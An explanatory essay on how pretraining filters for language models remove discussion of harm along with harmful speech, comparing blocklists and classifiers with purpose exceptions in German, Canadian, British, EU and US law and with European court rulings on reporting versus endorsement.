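# Preserving discussion of harm while removing harmful speech from training data

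## Why filters remove writing about harm along with harmful speech

Developers of large language models train them on text from the web and commonly try to exclude harmful speech, meaning text that itself promotes hatred, violence, self-harm or crime. Much other writing reports, quotes, studies, condemns or teaches about such speech, or comes from people it targeted. This discussion of harm often contains the same words as the harmful speech, so a filter that removes the speech tends to remove the discussion too. Legislators, courts and social media companies faced this problem before AI developers did, and many of their solutions depend on distinguishing between repeating harmful speech and endorsing it.

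### The same words in a post, a news story and a judgment

On 29 July 2024, the day an attacker murdered three children at a dance class in the English town of Southport, a childminder named Lucy Connolly posted on X. She demanded mass deportation and called for arson against hotels that housed asylum seekers, with a swear word before "hotels" and an insult for the people inside. Connolly pleaded guilty to stirring up racial hatred and was sentenced to 31 months in prison. *Rex -v- Lucy Connelly* (Inman, 2024), the judge's sentencing remarks, quotes the post in full, as does *Lucy Connolly v R* (Holroyde, 2025), the Court of Appeal judgment that refused to shorten her sentence.

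News editors handled the words differently. In a story about a man who had reposted them, BreakingNews.ie masked the swear word with asterisks but printed the insult. The BBC's *How one woman's racist tweet sparked a free speech row* removed both the swear word and the insult, and put a content warning above the quotation.

A filter that discards every page containing the insult would remove Connolly's post, the BreakingNews.ie story and the appeal judgment. It would keep the BBC's story only because an editor had taken the word out. A filter that looked for the opening phrase of the call to arson would remove the BBC's story too.

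Word-list filters are generally most likely to remove writing that quotes offensive language exactly, so court opinions are especially exposed. In *The New Taboo* (2020), the law professors Kennedy and Volokh examine how American judges treat epithets in the record. They report, in an excerpt on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that more than 9,500 opinions since 2000 print one racial slur in full. Newspapers print such words far less often. In one case they discuss, the Kansas Supreme Court suspended a trial judge for using three vulgar words and quoted those words 62 times in explaining why. Some judges do avoid repeating such language, including the judge in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Sentencing Remarks Gerard Traynor* (2019), who refused to give the defendant's racist messages "the oxygen of publicity".

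### What a pretraining filter does

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The developer assembles a very large body of text, called the corpus, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. The procedure is the same regardless of who wrote the text or why. If a judge's ruling quotes a post, the model is trained to predict the quoted words just as it is in the original post, although the surrounding words differ.

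Most training text comes from the web. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes filtering sources such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the standard approach. Developers filter partly for quality, to remove duplicates, menus and gibberish. This may matter less now, since the same study found that large, sufficiently trained models tolerate nominally poor text and even benefit from it. However, the study concerned junk, so it does not establish what models learn from hateful text, which may be well written.

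Filtering against harm is a separate aim. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted their methods for removing harmful content into eight kinds. Developers' accounts of their filtering can be brief. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated removal of sexual and other "not safe for work" content, scrubbing of sensitive personal data, and plans for detection tailored to individual harms.

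The two filters that matter most here are blocklists and toxicity classifiers. A blocklist is a list of words or web addresses that trigger a text's removal. Blocklists are easy to run and inspect, and they are still in use. For example, *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-language model, describes word lists for removing profane content. A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how rude, hateful or otherwise harmful a text appears. Its makers train it on examples that people have rated, and the developer of the language model then picks a threshold and discards any text that scores above it. Unlike a blocklist, a classifier can in principle take a word's context into account.

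Three measures describe how well either device works, and a small invented corpus of 1,000 documents is enough to explain them.

| Documents | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful speech (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Discussion of harm (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Everything else (850) | 0 | 850 |

The filter flags 100 documents, and 40 of them are harmful, so its precision is 40%. It catches 40 of the 50 harmful documents, so its recall is 80%. The other 60 flagged documents are false positives, permitted text that the filter wrongly marks as harmful. All of them discuss harm, so the filter removes 60 of the 100 discussions. Overall accuracy is a cruder measure that obscures this loss, since the filter still sorts 930 of the 1,000 documents correctly. Adding words to the list might raise recall to 48 out of 50 while flagging 90 of the 100 discussions, which would lower precision to about 35%.

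In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or regional origin. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. The sample deliberately favoured sentences on which automated systems disagreed, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so this figure does not estimate the filters' precision across the web. The filters also missed harmful speech. A separate safety model classed as toxic or demeaning 2,948 sentences that all four filters had let through.

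### Use, mention and endorsement

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Saying that bananas have a peel *uses* the word, while saying that "bananas" has seven letters, or that Dan said "bananas", *mentions* it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to harmful language online. One of its examples pairs an antisemitic claim about greed with a reply that traces the claim to medieval stereotypes. The reply is counterspeech, speech that answers or refutes harmful speech, and it has to state the claim to refute it. Across 1,826 such pairs, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words. Reporters, researchers, teachers, lawyers and people giving testimony about abuse also need to repeat what someone said.

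A word list cannot distinguish harmful speech from writing about harm when both contain the same slur. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) tests this in Hinglish, a mixture of romanised Hindi and English, using pairs of sentences that share a subject and a slur and differ only in framing. On the 144 sentences that contain a slur, the rule "slur present, therefore misogynistic" is right exactly half the time. The test's design guarantees that score, so it doesn't measure how word lists perform on the web at large, but it does show that they ignore framing. A frontier language model labelled every pair correctly, so the sentences contain the information that a word list misses.

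Yadav and Bhardwaj's running example, a pair of sentences, also suggests that use and mention can be hard to tell apart. The sentence they label misogynistic translates as "She was called" followed by the slur. Many readers would take that as a report of abuse, which would make it a mention.

Even a perfect quotation detector would not be enough, because people quote for different purposes. Tyler Kay, the man in the BreakingNews.ie story, copied and pasted part of Connolly's post and added a hashtag supporting her. In *Rex v. Tyler Kay* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2024), the judge rejected his claim that he had not meant to stir up hatred and sentenced him to 38 months, seven more than Connolly received. Much of the evidence was outside the copied words, including a screenshot Kay had posted of a call to action against an immigration solicitors' office, with the comment "Let's go".

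So the same words can reach a reader through an admirer, a reporter or a judge who is condemning them. Of the three, only Kay, the admirer, endorsed the words, which means presenting harmful speech as one's own view or as something the audience should accept. Endorsement can be hard to detect. Inman noted that X users had quoted Connolly's post 58 times, but the count doesn't show how many of them approved of it. Gligorić and colleagues concede that a writer can hide real intent by framing harmful speech as a mention.

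A message can also endorse harm without using a banned word. As evidence of Connolly's views, Holroyde also cited a sarcastic message inviting anti-racism protesters to house migrants and sign a waiver in case a migrant attacked their families. Because it contains no slurs or swear words, a profanity list would keep it while discarding the judgment that quotes her worse post. Classifiers partly share this weakness. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services rely heavily on the names of social groups and struggle with hateful statements that avoid them.

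### Words that offend inside quotation marks

One objection from the philosophy of language is that quotation may not remove the harm of some words, especially slurs. Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued in 2013 that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, and that any occurrence breaks the prohibition, quoted or not. If they are right, a filter that ignores quotation marks makes less of a mistake than it seems to.

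Lepore still holds that slurs offend even when quoted, but he now explains this differently. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, point out that quoting a word ordinarily suspends its meaning. Someone who says that "ouch" means *ouch* expresses no pain. Because a quoted slur still offends, they conclude that the offence cannot come from the word's meaning. They attribute it to the word's sound and spelling, which carry associations built up over a history of abuse. This would explain why replacing letters with asterisks makes a slur less offensive. It would also explain why students took offence when an instructor mentioned a common Mandarin filler word that resembles an English slur, even though the instructor had said beforehand which word was coming.

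Defenders of the older view, that slurs carry a derogatory meaning, reply that quotation stops a speaker from asserting that meaning but doesn't stop a hearer from thinking of it. The sentence "'Hitler' is a German surname" makes no claim about the dictator but still brings him to mind, and a word that only sounds like a slur can bring the slur to mind in the same way. They also distinguish offending people from derogating them, since a dictionary entry for a slur may upset a reader without demeaning the group the slur names. Finally, they argue that if slurs offended only because people had banned them, a quoted slur ought to offend as much as one hurled at someone, and it does not seem to.

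*Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2023) compared how offensive people found Italian slurs in plain statements and in three forms of reported speech: direct quotation, partial quotation and indirect report. Participants found the slurs less offensive in all three forms than in plain statements, but still offensive. They found slurs in indirect reports, which have no quotation marks, more offensive than slurs in direct quotation. The paper suggests that speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from the word.

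Quoting a slur therefore does not remove all of its harm to readers. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the removal. Stojnić and Lepore reject blanket censorship, and hold that a quoted slur can serve a teaching, artistic or political purpose worth the risk. Their theory is about the associations a word triggers in people, and experiments on offended readers cannot establish whether a language model acquires anything similar from a quoted slur.

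### Harm to readers, illegality and what a model learns

People remove text for at least three reasons, which are easy to run together because they often pick out the same pages.

The most familiar reason is that the text would harm someone who reads it. The BBC's warning and BreakingNews.ie's asterisks are meant to protect readers. So was Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which the stock-image company compiled to keep certain words out of its search suggestions. Its test for including a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The list later became a filter for C4, an early web corpus for language models, though Shutterstock's test didn't cover what a program might learn from a page containing a listed word.

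A second reason is that spreading the text is illegal. Under section 19 of the Public Order Act 1986, the law that Connolly broke, the words must be threatening, abusive or insulting. The person who publishes them must also intend to stir up racial hatred, or racial hatred must be likely to result "having regard to all the circumstances". A court that reprints the post to explain its sentence publishes the same words with a different intent and in very different circumstances. Because the legal test applies to the act of publication, the same text can be illegal to publish in one case and legal in another.

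The third reason, which applies only to training data, is that a model would learn from the text and might later behave accordingly. This can make text a candidate for removal even when it is lawful and offends nobody. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers filtered out discussion of AI, including nearly all negative portrayals of AI systems, to test whether reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They accepted low precision in order to miss as little as possible. Their keyword rules flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and they caution that such rules are probably unsuitable for production models. The rules target both newspaper columns that warn about dangerous AI and stories that celebrate it.

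Almost all of societies' experience in separating harmful speech from discussion of it comes from protecting readers and policing publication. Statutes make exceptions for reporting and research, courts have ruled on when a quotation amounts to endorsement, and moderators have applied platform rules to enormous numbers of posts. Developers who filter a corpus because of what a model would learn have much less experience to draw on. The rules made for readers and publishers depend on what an author intended and how an audience was likely to react, but a pretraining filter usually has only the text of the page and needs to predict how that page will affect a model.

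## Bans on speech that exempt reporting, teaching, research and art

Read literally, a ban on displaying swastikas covers a history textbook, and a ban on possessing bomb-making manuals covers a reporter investigating the people who circulate them. Since the 1960s, legislatures have addressed this by writing purpose exceptions, clauses that permit otherwise banned material for reporting, teaching, research, art or condemnation. Germany, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union all have such exceptions, but they differ on who must prove the purpose, whether the exception applies to the speaker, the text or the act, and what happens when the purpose is unclear.

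### Germany's list of protected purposes

Section 86 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to distribute the propaganda of certain banned organisations, including Nazi ones, and section 86a makes it a crime to use their symbols publicly. Material counts as propaganda only if its content opposes the democratic constitutional order or understanding between peoples, so a court first examines what the material says.

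The exception, which German lawyers call the social adequacy clause, lifts the ban when "the material or the act" serves a protected purpose. The version reproduced by bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, lists civic education, defence against unconstitutional movements, art, scholarship, research, teaching, and reporting on current or historical events. It ends with "or similar purposes", which leaves the list open. The clause is section 86(3) in that older version but is now section 86(4), and section 86a(3) extends it to symbols.

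The clause covers both material and acts, so a documentary can qualify because of its content, and a Nazi flag can qualify because a museum displays it. The clause does not mention the speaker's profession or good faith.

German criminal courts investigate the facts themselves, so neither side carries a formal burden of proof, and any remaining factual doubt favours the accused. Doubt about what an image means, however, can count against the accused. Judges have created a further exception for symbols used against Nazism, but a Bavarian judgment, *Strafbarkeit nach § 86a StGB wegen Verwendens einer ein Hakenkreuz enthaltenden Karikatur* (2023), limits it to images whose opposition to Nazism is obvious at first sight.

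### Canada's protection for people who point out hatred

Section 319(2) of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) bans wilfully promoting hatred against an identifiable group, except in private conversation. Section 319(3)(d) protects a person who, in good faith, meant to point out hateful matter "for the purpose of removal". It would cover, for example, a resident who reposts an antisemitic leaflet while asking the council to take the copies down. The clause is still in force in the text current to September 2026.

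This exception depends on the speaker's intent. If two people post the same leaflet with the same caption, and only one sincerely wants it removed, only that person can rely on the exception. The exception is also too narrow to clearly cover a historian who reprints the leaflet for readers to study. Another defence covers statements on subjects of public interest, but only if the speaker reasonably believed them to be true, and the historian doesn't believe the leaflet. The historian is protected mainly by the definition of the offence, because someone who quotes a leaflet to explain it is not wilfully promoting hatred.

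The accused must "establish" only the defence of truth. Under the ordinary rule of Canadian criminal law, once there is some evidence for any of the other defences, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors also need the Attorney General's consent to bring a case. None of these defences applies to the separate offence in section 319(1) of inciting hatred in a public place in a way likely to lead to a breach of the peace.

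Bill C-9 of 2025, the Combatting Hate Act, added one exception and repealed another, section 319(3)(b), which had protected opinions expressed in good faith on a religious subject or based on belief in a religious text. The Senate passed the bill by 45 votes to 13 on 4 June 2026 without restoring any protection for religious speech (Amundson, *Religious speech protection in Bill C-9 fails to pass Senate*, The Catholic Register, 2026). The bill completed its passage through Parliament on 17 June and came into force on 18 July.

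The act also created an offence of wilfully promoting hatred by publicly displaying certain symbols, including the Nazi swastika, the SS bolts, a noose, and symbols associated with listed terrorist groups. The new offence has its own exception for displays with a legitimate purpose, "including a legitimate purpose related to journalism, education or art", provided the purpose is not contrary to the public interest. A second defence repeats the older protection for pointing out hatred to have it removed.

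Parliament repealed a clause that protected people stating their own beliefs and added one that mainly protects people showing someone else's symbol. Religious speech does not always divide neatly into endorsing and quoting, because a preacher who reads a hostile passage of scripture aloud may be doing both. Such a preacher must now rely on the remaining defences or argue that the reading did not wilfully promote hatred. Under the code, a statement does not promote hatred solely because it "discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends".

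### Possessing instructions and spreading encouragement in British law

British law treats information that would help someone carry out an attack separately from text that encourages one. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime to collect or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

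In *K v R* (2008), the Court of Appeal set out the limits of the section 58 offence. K had an al-Qaeda training manual and two other texts, one of which argued that Muslims must work to establish an Islamic state. The court held that the offence covers only documents likely to give practical assistance, and rejected the prosecution's argument that a document urging terrorism was "useful" to terrorists. The prosecution also accepted that its reading would cover a London street atlas if the owner meant to give it to an attacker. The court rejected this too, holding that the document itself must call for an explanation and that outside evidence of a plot cannot make an innocuous document illegal.

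So once a document's text brings it under section 58, whether the possessor has an excuse depends on their circumstances. The section originally offered only a "reasonable excuse" defence, which it did not define. In *K v R* the court took this to mean any purpose other than terrorism. The House of Lords, then the highest court, overturned that reading in 2009, in a ruling quoted at length in the European Court of Human Rights' *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011). The Lords gave the example of a man with a document about the Home Secretary's security system, whom the lower court's reading would have acquitted if he proved that he only wanted to burgle her house. They held that the jury must decide whether an excuse is actually reasonable, and that it may consider the accused's background and associates and how long he had the material.

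The 2019 amendments added specific excuses, including possessing a document for the purposes of "carrying out work as a journalist" or "academic research". A jury that accepts such a purpose does not have to consider whether it was reasonable. The exception depends on what the person was doing with the document, so being a journalist does not protect someone who keeps a bomb manual for some other reason. The list of excuses is not exhaustive.

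Under the wording of section 58, the accused must "prove" an excuse, but section 118 of the same act, headed *Defences* (2000), greatly reduces this burden. The accused needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. The Lords gave the example of a man caught with the al-Qaeda manual who says he found it on a train and was taking it to the police. If that would be a reasonable excuse, the jury must acquit him unless the prosecution proves the story false.

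Uncertainty about the law may still harm the accused. Pa Monde Jobe, who had the al-Qaeda manual and other extremist files, said he had been researching military training in his native Gambia. He pleaded guilty, withdrew the plea after *K v R* seemed to give him a defence, and pleaded guilty again after the Lords overturned it. By then he had spent so long in custody that a guilty plea meant almost immediate release, whereas a trial risked a longer sentence. He complained to the European Court that nobody could know in advance what a jury would find reasonable. The court held that the Lords' ruling had made the law clear enough.

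*Terrorism Act 2006, Section 2* (2006) covers the distribution of terrorist publications, which include those a reasonable person would understand as encouraging terrorism and those that are useful for terrorism. A person who distributes material of the first kind has a defence if it "neither expressed his views nor had his endorsement" and this was clear in all the circumstances. The accused must show both, and the defence fails if the prosecution proves that the accused intended to encourage terrorism.

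The defence does not cover useful material, as the official notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006* (2006) confirm. This makes sense, because a newspaper that condemns a call to violence can change how readers take it, but a bomb recipe works just as well under a condemning headline. The safeguard for useful material is instead in the definition of a terrorist publication, which covers such material only if at least some of its audience would understand that it was supplied wholly or mainly to help terrorists. A chemistry textbook is therefore not a terrorist publication merely because a bomber could learn from it.

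### The European Union's exemption and the one-hour rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) targets the material itself, whereas the three national laws punish people, usually after a trial. The regulation lets national authorities order online hosting services, such as social media and video-sharing sites, to remove terrorist content within one hour. Its definition of terrorist content covers incitement, glorification and recruitment, as well as instructions for making weapons for use in terrorist offences.

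Article 1(3) of the EU regulation on terrorist content online exempts material disseminated to the public for "educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes", as quoted in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Regulation on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online enters into force*. It also exempts material disseminated to prevent or counter terrorism, and polemical or controversial views expressed in public debate. Unlike the British non-endorsement defence, the exemption applies to every kind of terrorist content, including instructions.

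The exemption applies to the act of dissemination, so an execution video can be terrorist content on a supporter's account and exempt in a news report. To prevent people from exempting propaganda by labelling it as education, Article 1(3) requires an assessment of the "true purpose" of the dissemination. The regulation's preamble tells authorities and hosts to consider the wording, the context and the potential for harm. If a sanctioned terrorist group produced the material, that is an important factor in favour of removal. If the uploader has editorial responsibility, decisions should also take journalistic standards into account. There may therefore be evidence both for and against removal when a newspaper republishes such a group's video.

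The authority assesses the material's purpose and must give reasons in its order, but nobody has to prove that purpose at a hearing before the material is removed. Hosts make their own assessments when they remove material without an order. An uploader or host who disagrees can go to court only after the removal, and the regulation does not require doubtful material to stay up in the meantime.

The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) interviewed 62 officials, company staff and outside experts for *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) and found that nobody had yet used the right to challenge a removal order in court. This is weak evidence that the orders were correct because, as FRA points out, a post about current events may have lost its relevance before a court could rule, and an uploader may have to sue in another country. The agency recommended that hosts have an effective chance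 to challenge an order before complying when there is a justified concern that the material is not terrorist content. In February 2026 the European Commission announced that it would complete its own evaluation of the regulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026).

### Why an exception did not save an American ban

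The United States has no general ban on hate speech, and the First Amendment would prevent most of the laws described above. The leading case on whether a purpose exception can make a broad speech ban constitutional arose from a 1999 federal law that made it a crime to create, sell or possess depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. Congress exempted depictions with "serious religious, political, scientific, educational, journalistic, historical, or artistic value". Robert Stevens received a 37-month prison sentence under the law for selling videos of dogfights.

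In *United States v. Stevens* (2010) the Supreme Court struck the law down by eight votes to one. The Court's first concern was that the law covered too much. It applied to depictions of someone intentionally wounding or killing an animal if the conduct was illegal where the depiction was made, sold or possessed. Hunting is illegal in Washington, DC, so the law could apply to an ordinary hunting magazine sold there, even if the hunts it showed were lawful.

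The government replied that the exception would protect such magazines, because "serious" value meant only more than a scant amount. The court held that "serious" means much more than that, and that many hunting videos are just entertainment. More fundamentally, it objected that most of what people say to one another has no serious religious, political, scientific or artistic value, and the constitution protects it anyway. American law uses a serious-value test for obscenity, a narrow category already outside constitutional protection, but the court refused to make serious value a condition for protecting speech in general.

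The government also promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the court refused to rely on that promise to uphold the law. Later in 2010, Congress replaced the law with a narrower ban on obscene videos of animals being crushed or otherwise tortured. British judges have been more willing to rely on prosecutors. In the 2009 ruling on section 58, the Lords said that requiring the Director of Public Prosecutions to consent to each case was a safeguard against unwarranted prosecutions.

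The court's objection applies to any list of worthy purposes, because a broad ban still covers everything the list omits. The German, Canadian, British and EU clauses name journalists, teachers, researchers or artists in various combinations, but none of them names people who describe abuse they have suffered. A victim who quotes a threat in an online forum would have to show that the account fits an open-ended phrase such as Germany's "similar purposes", or that the ban did not cover it in the first place.

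## How courts tell reporting from endorsement

A law can exempt reporting, but judges must still decide whether a particular broadcast, link or picture reports harmful speech or promotes it. Many of the leading European rulings come from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the convention protects freedom of expression and allows a state to restrict it only when "necessary in a democratic society". People usually have to lose in their own country's courts before they can complain to the Court, so several sets of judges have usually examined the same material before it rules.

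### A television interview with the Greenjackets

In 1985 a Danish newspaper described the racism of the Greenjackets, a group of young people in the Østerbro district of Copenhagen. Jens Olaf Jersild, a journalist at the broadcaster Danmarks Radio, followed up the story by interviewing three members for its Sunday News Magazine. He cut the interview from five to six hours to a few minutes. On air, the young men called black people animals rather than human beings, accused immigrants of dealing drugs, and described throwing white paint through a family's window into a man's face.

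Nobody complained to the broadcaster, but the Bishop of Ålborg complained to the Minister of Justice. Prosecutors charged the three with making racist statements in public, and charged Jersild and his head of news with helping them. The Copenhagen City Court convicted all five and fined Jersild 1,000 kroner.

The Danish courts reasoned that the remarks would hardly have been a crime without Jersild, because they became clearly punishable only when they reached a wide audience. He had sought the young men out, expected racist statements and encouraged them, and he had kept the crude remarks when he edited the film. The City Court also noted that the young men drank beer the broadcaster had partly paid for, and that the item contained no counterbalancing comment. Jersild lost his appeals by five votes to one in the High Court and four to one in the Supreme Court. The dissenting Supreme Court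 judge thought that, given the nature of the views, a balancing comment would have served no useful purpose.

In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by twelve votes to seven that the conviction breached Article 10. It asked whether the item as a whole "appeared from an objective point of view" to have the purpose of spreading racist ideas. Under this test, a court judges the purpose by what a viewer could find in the broadcast itself.

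The majority began with the presenter's introduction, which mentioned the current debate about racism in Denmark and told viewers that the item would show who these people were and how they thought. The programme also distanced itself from the young men by calling them extremists, reporting their support for the Ku Klux Klan and bringing up their criminal records. When one of them claimed that black people were not human, Jersild replied that many black people in the United States had important jobs. The majority also took into account that this was a serious programme for well-informed viewers. The way Jersild prepared the item counted against him, but not heavily enough to justify a conviction. Nobody disputed that his purpose was not racist, though the Danish courts had apparently not considered this in their judgments.

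The item never explicitly stated that racism is immoral, dangerous or illegal. The majority thought this did not matter, given the other signs of distance from the racist views, the shortness of the item and journalists' freedom to choose how they report. The Court held that a state needs "particularly strong reasons" to punish a journalist for helping to spread what an interviewee said. It considered the small size of Denmark's fine irrelevant because the journalist had still been convicted.

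The Court added that Article 10 did not protect the young men's own remarks. The journalist could therefore lawfully broadcast statements that the speakers could be convicted of making.

Four of the dissenters, including the Court's president, wrote that because Jersild had cut the interview down to its crudest remarks, he had to add "at least a clear statement of disapproval". After watching the film and reading the transcript, they thought the majority was finding disapproval in "cryptic remarks". They warned that some viewers might have found support for their prejudices, and asked how the people the Greenjackets had called subhuman would feel. The other three dissenters thought it too optimistic to expect viewers to recoil from what they saw.

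Neither side had good evidence of how viewers reacted. Few people had complained, but the Danish government argued that immigrants might not know enough Danish to complain, or might fear reprisals. The judges therefore had to predict whether viewers would notice disapproval that nobody had stated, and they disagreed. They also disagreed about whether the journalist or the people degraded by the remarks should bear the risk that some viewers would miss it.

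### When coverage becomes promotion

Danish judges found no such distance in the programmes of Roj TV, a mainly Kurdish-language satellite channel based in Denmark. The channel covered the conflict between Turkey and the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the European Union had listed as a terrorist organisation since 2002. In 2007 and 2008 Denmark's broadcasting regulator rejected complaints from Turkey, finding that the channel merely broadcast information and opinions and that its violent images reflected real violence. Prosecutors later charged the channel with promoting terrorism, and the Copenhagen City Court convicted it in 2012.

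*Roj TV A/S v. Denmark* (2018), the Strasbourg court's decision on the channel's complaint, describes how the City Court assessed the evidence. The City Court watched about 15 hours of extracts and found that the channel relied mainly on the PKK and its supporters as sources. In a number of programmes, PKK leaders speaking by telephone called for revolt while the host listened passively. The host called the arrest of the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, an international plot, and the channel honoured dead fighters as heroes and martyrs. Investigators also searched the channel's premises and obtained financial records, from which the City Court concluded that the PKK had financed the channel to a significant extent.

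The Danish courts differed on how much footage was enough to convict the channel. The City Court held that propaganda required steady incitement. Because it had seen only one extract from 2006 and three from 2007, it convicted the channel only for the period from February 2008. The High Court watched more than 30 hours, decided that the extracts were representative, and extended the conviction back to June 2006. It fined the channel 5 million kroner and took away its right to broadcast. The Supreme Court considered only the broadcasting ban, which it upheld by five votes to two.

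The European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the channel's complaint. It applied Article 17 of the convention, which stops people from using convention rights to destroy the rights of others, because of the incitement to violence, the wide television audience and the importance of preventing terrorism. This left the channel with no protection under Article 10, so the Court did not consider whether the punishment was necessary, a question it had weighed in Jersild's case.

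Jersild and Roj TV both gave airtime to extremists without condemning them outright. But Jersild's programme labelled its interviewees and challenged one of their claims, and his item took up only a few minutes of a programme that also covered South African martial law and the novelist Heinrich Böll. Over four years, Roj TV repeatedly broadcast calls to join the fight, its host adopted the PKK's language, and the PKK partly funded it. The Court did not mention Jersild's case in its reasoning in Roj TV, so it did not say which of these differences mattered most. A transcript would show some of the differences, but not the funding.

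### Endorsing, repeating and linking

In September 2013 a group of apparently drunk football supporters stopped their bus at a mostly Roma primary school in Konyár, Hungary, and shouted racist abuse and threats at the pupils. A local Roma leader told an interviewer that the attackers were members of Jobbik, a political party. The news site 444.hu reported the attack and linked to the interview on YouTube. Jobbik sued for defamation and won. The Hungarian courts held that anyone who makes a false statement available is liable for spreading it, even if they acted in good faith.

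The site's owner complained to Strasbourg, and in *Magyar Jeti Zrt v. Hungary* (2018) the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of Article 10. It held that judges must assess each link individually, and listed five questions:

1. Did the journalist endorse the content?
2. Did the journalist repeat it without endorsing it?
3. Did the journalist only link to it, without endorsing or repeating it?
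4. Did the journalist know that it was defamatory or otherwise unlawful, or have good reason to know?
5. Did the journalist act in good faith, follow journalistic ethics and take the care expected of a responsible reporter?

The 444.hu article said only that the interview was on YouTube. It did not endorse or repeat the defamatory accusation, or even name Jobbik. The Court also thought the journalist could reasonably have taken the interview for acceptable criticism of a political party. The first Hungarian court had found that the site's staff worked carefully, and it refused to award damages against them, but it still ordered them to delete the link and publish parts of the judgment.

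The Court said that a general duty for journalists to distance themselves formally from every offensive quotation would be incompatible with the role of the press. This confirmed the majority's view in *Jersild*. But the Court left open the possibility that journalists could sometimes be liable for merely repeating a statement, for example if they acted in bad faith.

The five questions come from a dispute about a political party's reputation, and parties have to tolerate more criticism than private individuals do. The Court also relied on the facts that a link does not itself show the reader the linked words and that the person who posts it does not control what the linked page later contains. Someone who copies the words into an article can't use either argument and has to rely on the Court's more guarded remarks about repetition.

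### Opposition that is obvious at first glance

German judges usually ask a narrower question about Nazi symbols. In *3 StR 486/06* (2007), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) explained the judge-made exemption for symbols used against Nazism. The defendant sold CDs, clothing and stickers to punks from a shop and by mail order. Many of the items showed a swastika crossed out, smashed or being thrown into a bin. A regional court had fined him for selling them.

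The BGH acquitted him. It explained that the ban is meant to prevent a Nazi revival, or the appearance of one, and to stop the symbols from becoming so familiar that Nazis could safely use them again. A clearly crossed-out swastika does not undermine these aims, so it is exempt, but only if an observer can immediately recognise the opposition to Nazism. Displaying an ambiguous image is still an offence, and a crossed-out swastika may be ambiguous if the line through it is too thin to see at a distance. Neither the seller's profit motive nor the number of copies affected the outcome.

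One of his designs adapted the common pictogram of a figure dropping litter into a bin, replacing the litter with a swastika. The BGH found it far-fetched to suggest that the figure's outstretched arm might be giving a Hitler salute. A far-right group had borrowed the same design and added captions in which it said that the protest amused it and that it would march on. The court held that the captions reversed the picture's meaning and made the group's version illegal.

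Only one of the seller's items failed the test, a CD sleeve that showed Hitler beside an intact swastika. An average observer could not tell from the few printed words whether the seller opposed Hitler, and a lyric on the back that insulted fascists did not make the opposition obvious. The court acquitted the seller on this item too, because prosecutors could not prove that he had noticed the problem.

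In 2014 an employment office asked the daughter of Hans Burkhard Nix, a Munich blogger, for her latest school report. She was of German and Nepalese origin, and Nix believed that the office wanted to push her into low-paid work because of her background. He wrote six blog posts about the dispute. The third began with a photograph of the SS leader Heinrich Himmler wearing a swastika armband, next to a quotation in which Himmler said that parents in occupied Eastern Europe who wanted a good education for their children had to apply to the SS and police. Nix said that he was comparing the office's methods with those of the Nazis. The Munich courts convicted him because the text under the picture did not explain the comparison and his rejection of Nazism was not obvious.

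In *Nix v. Germany* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected his complaint. It accepted that Nix had not meant to spread propaganda or hatred, and that he may have wanted to contribute to a public debate. But the post did not mention racism or his daughter's origins and had no visible link to the rest of the series, so the Court held that the German judges could consider it on its own. It called the exemption for "obvious and clear" opposition an important safeguard for free expression. The Court also said that states that had experienced Nazism may have a special moral responsibility to distance themselves from its atrocities.

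An article published by Reason (2025) objects that the Court considers context and double meanings when it judges other political symbols, but not Nazi ones. The Court had said that Himmler's picture could stand only for Nazi ideology, while the communist red star can have several meanings. However, a symbol with only one meaning can appear in an accusation as well as in propaganda, so this difference does not show why Nix used the picture. The criticism is less fair to the rest of the decision, since the Court did look for an explanation in the text of the post.

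### Irony and Nazi slogans since 2024

Irony can fail a rule that requires opposition to be obvious at first glance, because the audience has to notice that the speaker does not mean the words literally.

In August 2023 a man carried a home-made sign at a Munich demonstration against the Covid policies of Markus Söder, Bavaria's premier. The sign read, in German, "Long Söder is curable! Only on 8 October 2023!", giving the date of the state election. He had drawn the S in "Söder" as a Sig rune, a lightning-shaped symbol that a branch of the Hitler Youth had used. Bavaria's highest regional court, the BayObLG, upheld his conviction in *Verwendung der einfachen Sigrune als nationalsozialistisches Kennzeichen anlässlich einer Demonstration* (2026).

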